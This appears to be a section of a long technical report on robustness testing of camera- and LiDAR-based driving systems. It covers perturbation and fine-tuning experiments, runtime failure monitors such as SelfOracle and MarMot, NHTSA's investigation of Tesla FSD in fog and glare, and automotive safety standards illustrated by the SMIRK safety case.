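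This comparison is rough because the steering models, training data and roads all differed, and the Passat made only one run per case. A better experiment would test the same perturbations in a simulated copy of this street and car. The group has published no such comparison for the Passat.

### The system that drives by laser scanner

The team also tested a modular system on the same car, with separate stages for finding obstacles, planning a path and steering. The first stage uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Of the 20 LiDAR perturbations that ran on the car, 16 caused failures, mostly collisions, and several did so even at the lowest severity. Offline results predicted failures even less well than for the camera model, with a correlation of 0.40 between lost detections and the failure rate. Impulse noise, for example, lost only about 4% of the detections but caused a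 failure at all three severities, while one method of thinning out the laser points lost about a quarter and caused no failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked cars briefly disappeared from the system's detections and then reappeared, which may have kept the planner from producing a stable path. An average detection rate doesn't show whether the missing detections are spread out or clustered at a critical moment. The perturbations, their severities and the routes differed from those in the camera tests, so the higher share of failures doesn't mean that LiDAR is less safe than a camera.

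### Fine-tuning on perturbed images

Perturbed images can also serve as training data. Both PerturbationDrive studies tested whether fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples, makes the car more robust in conditions that the perturbations only loosely imitate. This is a harder test than DeepTest's, which used the same artificial fog and rain for retraining and testing.

In the 2025 benchmark, the team fine-tuned the Udacity model on two new roads with perturbed images. A conventional controller that knew the car's exact position supplied the correct steering. The team then tested the model on other roads, in weather generated by the simulator rather than by PerturbationDrive. The success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow.

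Part of this gain may come from training on two more roads, rather than from the perturbations. The success rate in clear conditions also rose, from 64% to 78%, and several of the test roads were very different from the original training roads. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a third model, fine-tuned on the same two roads with unchanged images.

The largest reported gain in success rate is from 5% to 85%, under a dark, overcast sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper lists seven failures for the original model in that condition. Although the text mentions 15 roads, the other percentages all fit a total of 14, and seven failures on 14 roads would be a success rate of 50%.

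For the Passat, the team made one perturbed copy of every training image, with a random perturbation and severity, and trained on the originals and copies together. They then drove the full street three times with each model in each of five real conditions:

| Condition | Baseline completed | Where the baseline's failed runs ended | Fine-tuned model completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
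| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | Between 43% and 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | Between 35% and 61% | 3 of 3 |

(The method section also names heavy cloud, but the results table has no row for it.)

In the four difficult conditions, the baseline completed 1 of 12 runs and the fine-tuned model completed all 12. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the team alternated between the two models, so a change in the weather is unlikely to have favoured one of them. In normal conditions, the fine-tuned model also stayed slightly closer to the reference path, with an average cross-track error of 1.02, compared with 1.18 for the baseline.

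This is the study's most encouraging result. Most of the perturbations look nothing like mud or a wet street, yet training on them was enough for the car to handle both. The variety of the perturbations may matter more than their exact effects, because variety would stop the model from relying on details that change with the weather. The experiment can't confirm this, because the team did not compare the full set of perturbations with a simpler one. Random changes in brightness and blur might have worked nearly as well.

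### Real raindrops and synthetic ones

The baseline had passed the synthetic raindrops at severity 5, the highest setting. With real raindrops, it failed all three runs.

The synthetic-drop test used the shorter route, while the real-drop test used the full street, which has an extra 70 metres at the start. That extra distance doesn't explain the failures, because the real-rain runs ended well beyond it, between 35% and 61% of the way along the street, or roughly 160 to 275 metres from its start.

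Real drops also bend light and blur what is behind them, and they may come with a wet road and a darker sky. The baseline failed two of three runs on wet ground alone. The synthetic test changed only the drops. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that this model could handle rain on the lens, but the car would have collided or oversteered in real rain.

The synthetic glare was a better guide to the effect of real sun. The baseline failed at severity 3 and above with synthetic glare, and it failed every run in real sun. However, the synthetic glare made the car turn too little in a bend about halfway along the route, while two of the three runs in real sun ended in a collision within the first 15%.

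A model's failure on a perturbation test therefore seems more informative than a pass, at least for weather. Nobody has measured how often this holds, because the study has only two closely matched pairs of synthetic and real conditions.

### How far the Passat results reach

All of the real driving took place on one street, with one car, at 20 km/h. The team trained the model on recordings of 150 drives along the same street. They recorded the training data in autumn and tested in winter, with parked cars in different places, so the model could not just repeat a memorised drive. But the bends, the houses and the width of the road were the same as in the recordings. The fine-tuned model's 12 successful runs show that it can cope with mud and glare on a familiar street, which would be useful for a shuttle bus on a fixed route, but they are weak evidence of how it would drive on a street it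 wasn't trained on.

Three runs per condition is also a small sample. A model that fails one run in five would still complete three in a row about half the time, and all 12 runs about 7% of the time, so the results can't rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable on a public road.

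## Detecting degraded camera images: research monitors and the US investigation of Tesla

A steering model outputs a steering command for every image it receives, even one whitened by glare. DAVE-2 has no second output to signal that the road is no longer visible. Training on perturbed images helped the Passat handle real glare and raindrops, but developers can't train for every condition that will affect a camera. A car may therefore also need a monitor, a separate program that detects unreliable images early enough for the car to slow down or the driver to take over.

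Researchers have tested several monitors in simulators and on small cars, and have published how often the monitors miss failures or raise false alarms. Tesla's cars have the company's own monitor, and the US road-safety regulator is investigating whether it warns drivers in time. The regulator has had to ask Tesla for figures like those the researchers published.

### SelfOracle: an alarm based on reconstruction error

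*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presented SelfOracle, a monitor that uses only the camera images and needs no access to the steering model. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder has to learn what its training images have in common. Stocco and Calzana trained it only on normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well but does poorly on unfamiliar ones, such as a road in heavy rain at night.

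The reconstruction error e is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

e = (1 / (W × H × C)) × Σ (x − x′)²

W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, and C is the number of colour channels. This method needs no examples of bad weather or crashes, which is useful because developers can't collect examples of conditions they haven't thought of.

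To decide how large an error should raise an alarm, the team first fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors on normal images. A developer then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the error that normal images exceed with that probability:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

F(θ) is the share of normal images with an error of θ or less, according to the fitted curve. In the team's example for DAVE-2, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of normal images gives a threshold of about 0.056, and accepting 1% gives about 0.065. The higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it also means that an image needs a larger error to trigger an alarm. To avoid alarms over a single odd frame, SelfOracle compares the average of the last few errors with the threshold.

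### How many failures SelfOracle predicted

The team trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch to drive in Udacity's simulator. Each model then drove three tracks in normal conditions and in seven changed ones: a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each type of weather. The effects grew stronger and weaker over 60 seconds. A failure meant that the car collided with something or left the road. A prediction counted only if the alarm came within a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the failure.

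The team tried four autoencoder designs and a fifth network that predicts each image from the ones before it. The next table compares SelfOracle, using one of the two best autoencoders, with DeepRoad's image check.

| Monitor | Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
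| SelfOracle | 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| DeepRoad's check | 5% | 172 of 526 (33%) | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| DeepRoad's check | 1% | 110 of 526 (21%) | 4.0% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but in its results table the 77% belongs to the 5% setting.)

These false-alarm rates are shares of three-second windows, so 4.6% means about one false alarm a minute in good conditions, and a driver would soon ignore them. At 0.2%, a false alarm comes roughly every 25 minutes. That is much more tolerable, but SelfOracle then misses 44% of the failures.

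In the changed conditions, SelfOracle raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones at the 5% setting, so about seven in ten alarms were false. Some of the false alarms would still be useful, because slowing down in heavy rain is sensible even if the car would have stayed on the road.

The paper reports predictions up to six seconds before a failure, and SelfOracle did only slightly worse at six seconds than closer to the failure. The team warns that this may be due to the test design, because the weather worsened gradually and the images looked unusual long before the car failed. SelfOracle may mostly have detected bad weather rather than signs of an approaching failure. Sudden glare at the end of a tunnel would give it much less time to predict a failure.

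DeepRoad's check does surprisingly badly here, given that it rejected every real rainy image in its own test. But telling rain from sunshine is easier than predicting a crash. The SelfOracle team also had to write its own version of the check, which may differ from the original, because DeepRoad's code was not public.

The team ran all these comparisons on recorded drives and never connected the alarm to the brakes, so the results don't show how many of the 405 failures a car could have avoided.

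### MarMot: checking for consistent steering during the drive

SelfOracle can't detect a badly trained steering model. Such a model may fail on an ordinary sunny image, which the autoencoder rebuilds well. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, addressed this by using metamorphic relations, the type of rule behind DeepTest, while the car is driving. Their monitor, MarMot, works in four steps:

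1. It makes a changed copy of the current camera image. The copy is slightly darker, has more contrast, has added noise, is slightly blurred, or is a mirror image.
2. It runs the steering model on the copy, without sending the result to the wheels.
3. It compares the result with the expected one. Mirroring should reverse the steering, and the other four changes should leave it almost the same.
4. It combines the differences from recent images and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

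For a mirrored copy, the uncertainty score u is

u = |−s − s′|

where s is the steering angle for the original and s′ the angle for the copy. If the model steers 5 degrees left on the original (s = −5), it should steer 5 degrees right on the copy. If it steers only 2 degrees right, the score is 3.

Ayerdi and colleagues found that the scores of some monitors did not fit any standard distribution, so they set each threshold in proportion to the highest score in the training data. This method is simpler than SelfOracle's, but it doesn't let a developer directly choose a false-alarm rate.

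On a small physical car, MarMot detected up to 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, and up to 100% of internal ones, such as a steering model trained on wrongly labelled images. In a simulator, it detected up to 54% and 88%, respectively. Overall, it did as well as or better than SelfOracle and two methods that measure how much several versions of a network disagree. It needs only one extra run of the steering model for each changed copy. That adds little computing for DAVE-2, but for a model with billions of parameters it would double the computing.

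MarMot checks whether the steering is consistent, which doesn't guarantee that it is right. A model that always steers straight ahead passes all five checks. In dense fog, the original image and the copy might both be almost uniformly grey, and the model could give the same wrong answer for both. Mirroring is also a problem on two-lane roads, because the copy shows the car on the wrong side. A model trained to keep right might then have a good reason to steer differently.

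### Newer monitors

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used reconstruction error, this time on a small real car. A network estimated from a camera image how likely the car was to remain safe. Such networks are often overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, so the team lowered the estimate when reconstruction error indicated that the image was unusual. They tested this in darkness and blur, and with a steering fault and a processing delay. The new method's estimates differed from the actual share of safe outcomes by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 18 for the best existing method.

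The reconstruction error also revealed most of the steering faults and delays, even though these don't change the image directly. They push the car off its usual path until the camera's view looks unusual, so a monitor that depends on this effect can only react after the car has begun to drive badly.

Monitors may not need access to the driving network's internal values. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD, an end-to-end model that plans a path. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used the internal values scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal values did not clearly improve the score.

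The test counted a planned path as a failure if it differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor that receives the planned path therefore already has one of the two paths used to define a failure. The team repeated the test with other failures, such as coming too close to other road users, and the network's internal values again did not measurably improve the monitor. This is encouraging for outside testers, who rarely have access to a company's network. However, the team judged the planned paths on recorded drives, so we don't know how many of these errors would have led to a crash.

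A warning also has to leave the driver enough time to act. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) presents LKAlert, which uses dash-cam video and vehicle data to forecast lane-keeping assistance failures one to three seconds ahead and explains each warning in words. Ul Haq and colleagues allowed 2.7 seconds for a driver to react, during which a car at 65 mph travels almost 80 metres. By that standard, a one-second warning is too short for a driver who isn't already watching the road.

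Some failures happen even when the camera image is clear. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025), a paper for the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE, presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in simulated drives. Foresee uses the positions and speeds of nearby road users to predict whose path might cross the car's. It then reruns the few seconds around each risky moment with a small change, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the other vehicle.

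The team tested two driving systems that use cameras and a laser scanner. With 10-second clips and up to four risky moments per drive, Foresee found about 122 collisions on average. Choosing the moments by SelfOracle's reconstruction error found 88, and choosing them at random found 53. The main tests took place in sunny weather and the danger came from other road users, so these results don't show that SelfOracle is poor at detecting degraded images. Foresee is also a tool for simulators, which supply every vehicle's exact position, and a camera-only car in fog may not have that information.

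### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other road users. Tesla began to remove radar from this task in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the system does so in time.

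| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla with FSD engaged hits and kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its crash report with NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation after four reported crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with nine crashes |
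| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a new information request |

According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the first four crashes involved a 2021 Model Y, which killed the pedestrian, and three Model 3s. One of the Model 3 reports alleged an injury. The investigation now covers nine crashes, including one death and one injury.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) closed the first stage of the investigation and presented the agency's preliminary findings. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

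On the same day, NHTSA opened the engineering analysis under the same title. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, compared with 2,410,002 in the first stage, and includes model years up to 2026. NHTSA will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall.

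### Tesla's update and its position

Tesla told NHTSA that, by its own estimate, its update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. "Affected" could mean anything from an earlier warning to an avoided crash. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated version. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

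Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that normal image processing discards. But this approach can't recover detail where light has overwhelmed the sensor, or remove fog or dust between the camera and the road.

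Tesla's public statements about the driver's role are inconsistent. In a footnote on its website, Tesla says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But when a user on X wrote that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla to comment on 15 examples, including both of these statements. Drivers who believe Musk's claim have less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

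### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

The 24 questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) cover much of what a researcher would report about a monitor. The agency asks for the thresholds for two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", with the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. It asks how many training and test images show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears, how soon an alert follows, and which conditions the system can't recognise.

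NHTSA has also asked Tesla about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause. In SelfOracle's results, moving from the 5% to the 1% setting almost eliminated false alarms in normal conditions, but the share of failures it missed rose from 23% to 44%. NHTSA asked whether Tesla saw a similar trade-off.

A correct detection helps little if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

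Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply and could be fined up to $27,874 a day if it did not. No reply had become public by early December.

The investigation still appears to be open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes it as ongoing, and NHTSA has announced no recall or closure since. NHTSA doesn't always find a defect when it investigates. On 4 December, as Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reported, the agency closed a separate Tesla case about claims of sudden acceleration. It attributed those incidents mainly to driver error and rejected the request for a recall.

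### Cameras with or without radar

Radar can measure the distance and relative speed of a vehicle ahead when glare or fog hides it from a camera. Critics of Tesla's design argue that a car with both sensors would have a backup in the conditions where these crashes happened. Musk has defended the removal of radar by arguing that when the two sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can be dangerous.

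Both arguments have some force. As Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* points out, radar produces false reflections, can misinterpret objects and needs careful combination with other sensors. Other sensors can fail in their own ways, as the laser-scanner tests on the Passat showed. But a disagreement between sensors can reveal that something is wrong. With cameras alone, the software has to detect poor image quality from the images themselves.

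Tesla submitted a document called "Radar Saves Us" during the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has requested the related tests and internal messages. The document isn't public, and its title isn't enough to settle the dispute, since the document may describe only a narrow technical case or the title may be a joke.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the truck's white side against a bright sky. The crash is poor evidence for either side of the argument about radar, because the car had radar as well as a camera.

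The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US transport accidents, found that Tesla's system in the 2016 crash was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so better performance against a bright sky might not have prevented the crash. A monitor like SelfOracle would probably not have helped either, because a clear highway on a sunny day looks like normal driving.

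### What investigators found and what remains inference

NHTSA's findings describe what FSD did and failed to do. They don't establish why, and at least four different faults could produce the same crash:

- The glare or dust left no usable information in the image.
- The information was there, but the driving network failed to detect the vehicle or person ahead.
- The detection system wrongly classified the image as good enough.
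- The detection system recognised the problem, but the alert came too late or was too easy to miss.

The faults need different remedies. More training images could help with the second and third, but the first requires another sensor or a slower car. The fourth is a problem of alert design. NHTSA's wording allows for both missed detections and late warnings, and its March documents don't list which occurred in each crash.

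The image perturbation tests in earlier sections mainly concern the second fault. The Tesla crashes, even those in real fog, may not be the same failure as a steering model's errors in synthetic fog, because the cars may not have been running a single end-to-end network. The car that killed the pedestrian in the November 2023 crash was probably running older software with separate stages, since Tesla reportedly moved FSD to such a network only in March 2024. The March documents give no software versions for the other eight crashes, and NHTSA asked for them in July.

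The tests on DAVE-2 and the Tesla investigation both support the conclusion that poor images can make camera-based driving unsafe, but they don't show that the two systems fail for the same reason.

### Why the crash reports can't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as the miles driven with FSD in fog or glare. Neither figure is available. Nine crashes would be one every 111,000 miles if FSD had driven 1 million miles in such conditions, but one every 11 million if it had driven 100 million. Dividing the crashes by the 3.2 million cars doesn't help, because some owners may use FSD every day and others hardly ever.

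The July request covers monthly mileage in each driving mode, but only from July 2024, after the fatal crash. It doesn't include a breakdown by visibility, so even a complete answer would leave the rate in fog or glare unknown.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Seven of the nine cases came from mandatory crash reports or the media, and two came from Tesla. The count also leaves out every case in which FSD failed to detect something but the driver braked in time, and those cases matter as much as the crashes for judging the detection system.

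It can also be hard to establish whether FSD was on. In the October 2026 crash, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. The crash can't simply be added to the nine because, according to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility contributed.

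Public records often leave out the details needed to check such cases. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*), but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from the federal records.

Comparing FSD with human drivers would require still more data, because people also crash in fog and low sun. An analyst would have to compare similar cars on similar roads in the same visibility, with and without FSD, and analyze each software version separately.

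## What road-vehicle safety standards require, and what these tests can show

When low sun shines into a car's camera, the car may fail to detect the vehicle ahead, even though the sensor works and the network's output follows from its training. Older car safety standards deal mainly with broken parts, so the industry has added others for systems that work as designed but are still unsafe.

These standards require the manufacturer to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Image perturbation tests can supply part of that evidence, but the standards don't specify how many foggy or blurred images a steering model must handle correctly.

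### Hazards with and without a fault

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. For a steering system, engineers would ask what happens if the camera cable comes loose or a memory error corrupts the steering command. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and whether the driver could still control the car. The standard requires stricter development and testing for hazards with worse ratings.

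ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that exist even when no part has failed. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as not accounting for low sun, or poor performance, such as a network that steers badly in low sun. Glare, fog and worn lane markings can all be "triggering conditions", the engineering term for conditions that set off the hazardous behaviour. The standard applies to driver assistance as well as driverless cars, so it is relevant to systems like Tesla's FSD.

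Image perturbations fall under both standards. Heavy noise may imitate a failing sensor, which ISO 26262 covers, while fog and glare fall under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so a billboard designed to mislead a steering model is out of scope, but an ordinary advertisement that happens to have the same effect would be a triggering condition.

ISO 21448 distinguishes between hazardous scenarios that engineers know about and those they don't. As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, engineers first test the system in the known scenarios. They then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to encounter any that remain. If the risk is still too high, they change the system and repeat the process.

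*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't cover a driver's alertness or readiness to take over. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

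| Document | Question for the engineer | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if a part malfunctions? | 2011, revised 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | What if everything works, but not well enough? | First, June 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Could errors in an AI component make the car unsafe? | First, December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Is the safety case for a driverless vehicle complete and sound? | Third, March 2023 |

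ISO lists ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. The third edition of UL 4600 added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). All four documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to follow them.

### What UN and EU approval rules demand

Approval rules are different because a manufacturer may need to meet them before it can sell a car. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules have two versions with a shared technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one becomes binding in places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan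 and South Korea. The other is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada can turn into national law.

The binding version is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of those countries object.

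The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions they are meant for). The rules do not cover Tesla's FSD as long as the driver has to supervise it. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Their evidence must include a safety case, an audited safety management system and results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They must also show that their simulation tools are credible, and must keep monitoring the cars after sale.

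The UN rules rely more on this evidence than on fixed test methods with pass marks, according to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This gives manufacturers more freedom but leaves much to the judgement of the authority reviewing the case. A guidance document is meant to make those judgements more consistent, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN forum expects to vote on it in March 2027. The motoring federation FIA cautions, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, that the rules are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

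The EU has binding rules for some driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on fixed routes, as well as automated parking. The current, amended version dates from 24 March 2026.

In its original form, the EU regulation lists low sun shining into cameras as an example of a critical scenario. The system must recognise rain, snow, fog and light intensity, and detect when conditions leave its operational design domain. It must then bring the car to a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate takes about seven seconds and 96 metres. A monitor that gives four seconds' warning, the minimum in the SelfOracle tests, would leave enough time for such a stop only below about 58 km/h.

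DAVE-2 could not meet these requirements without a separate monitor, and the manufacturer would need evidence that the monitor works.

The EU regulation doesn't set a maximum error for steering in fog either. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where available. They also have to report how uncertain their test results are. A perturbation test therefore needs a stated requirement to check, which the manufacturer has to justify.

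### SMIRK and the AMLAS method

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so Borg and colleagues built a system whose full safety case anyone can inspect. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. It doesn't steer, and unlike DAVE-2 it has separate stages. A radar detects an object, and if a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the detected object looks like the training data. SMIRK brakes if the detection also passes a final plausibility check.

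The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case contains 34 pieces of documentation.

The team followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

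1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet.
2. Turn them into specific requirements for the component.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Have it tested on data that played no part in development.
6. Install it in the full system and test that.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the method is for components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. It therefore suits DAVE-2, which learned from recorded steering, but not a model that learns by trial and error in a simulator.

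### From ghost braking to a test result

SMIRK could harm someone by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for something that isn't one, which the SMIRK team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case. A driver can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking, which could also be fatal.

To limit ghost braking, the team required the component to reject objects that don't resemble its training data. They also required that false positives within 80 metres occur in no more than 0.1% of images.

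The team simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, which stand in for other objects. They used different pedestrians and shapes for development, internal testing and final verification. The final verification used a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in the training data.

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, a standard object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. It gives each detection a confidence score, and the team set the cut-off at 0.448 to meet the 0.1% limit on the development data.

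In the final test, the detector produced 330 false positives on 158,066 images within 80 metres. This rate of 0.21% is twice the limit, so the detector failed the requirement on its own.

SMIRK's second network is a runtime monitor. It is an autoencoder, the type of network SelfOracle uses. If it rebuilds the detected object poorly, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. This reduced false positives to 23, or 0.015%, and the component passed.

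The monitor also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised the share of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. This was still below the team's limit of 7%.

### What SMIRK's percentages leave out

The detector's false-positive rate of 0.21% overstates how well it told pedestrians from other objects, because few test images came from scenes with other objects. Subtracting the images of the three pedestrians from the totals leaves only 1,000 images from scenes with cubes or pyramids, out of 208,884 at all distances. The detector alone reported a pedestrian in 456 of those 1,000 images, or 46%. If half of the test images had come from such scenes, its false-positive rate would have been about 23%.

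The monitor rejected all of these shapes, a much better result than the fall from 0.21% to 0.015% indicates. The remaining false positives were real pedestrians, mostly distant children, for whom braking would have been right. They counted as false positives because the detector had marked their positions too inaccurately.

The 3.2% of missed pedestrians is also unevenly spread. The monitor caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these involved the road worker. The two men and one woman in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because he looked different. The three test pedestrians appeared in the same set of scenes, so each should account for roughly a third of the close-range images. On that assumption, SMIRK missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of his close-range images, which is above the 7% limit, although the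 average is below it.

Another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian more than once. The results table, however, uses a failure limit of 3% of sequences instead of 1%. With the monitor on, 2.3% failed, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement as written.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. Outsiders can check the conclusion only because the team published detailed results, which is a strong argument for open safety cases. The numbers also show why a safety case should report results for each group of pedestrians or type of weather, since an average can hide the conditions in which a system is dangerous.

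The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem with the road worker. He appeared in only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, too few to reliably expose a weakness that affects less than a tenth of images. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian was running towards the car, which SMIRK hardly slowed from 58 km/h. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

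### Limits of the SMIRK case

SMIRK's evidence comes from a simulator where little varies apart from the clouds. Objects appear beside the road only if the team adds them, so the detector never encountered mailboxes, dogs or shadows. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but think the data and the tests of the installed system would need to change most.

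The operational design domain excludes fog, glare and dirt on the lens, so the safety case contains no evidence about them. The team first ran the autoencoder on the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but was too insensitive to reject the simple shapes. They then switched to the area around the detected object, which works better for shapes but may miss a change in the weather. A car may therefore need one monitor for unfamiliar objects and another for bad visibility.

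When SMIRK's monitor rejects an image, the system doesn't brake and leaves the driving to the human. A steering model has no such harmless default, because if a monitor rejects its input on a bend, something else still has to steer the car.

### Matching the tests to the evidence

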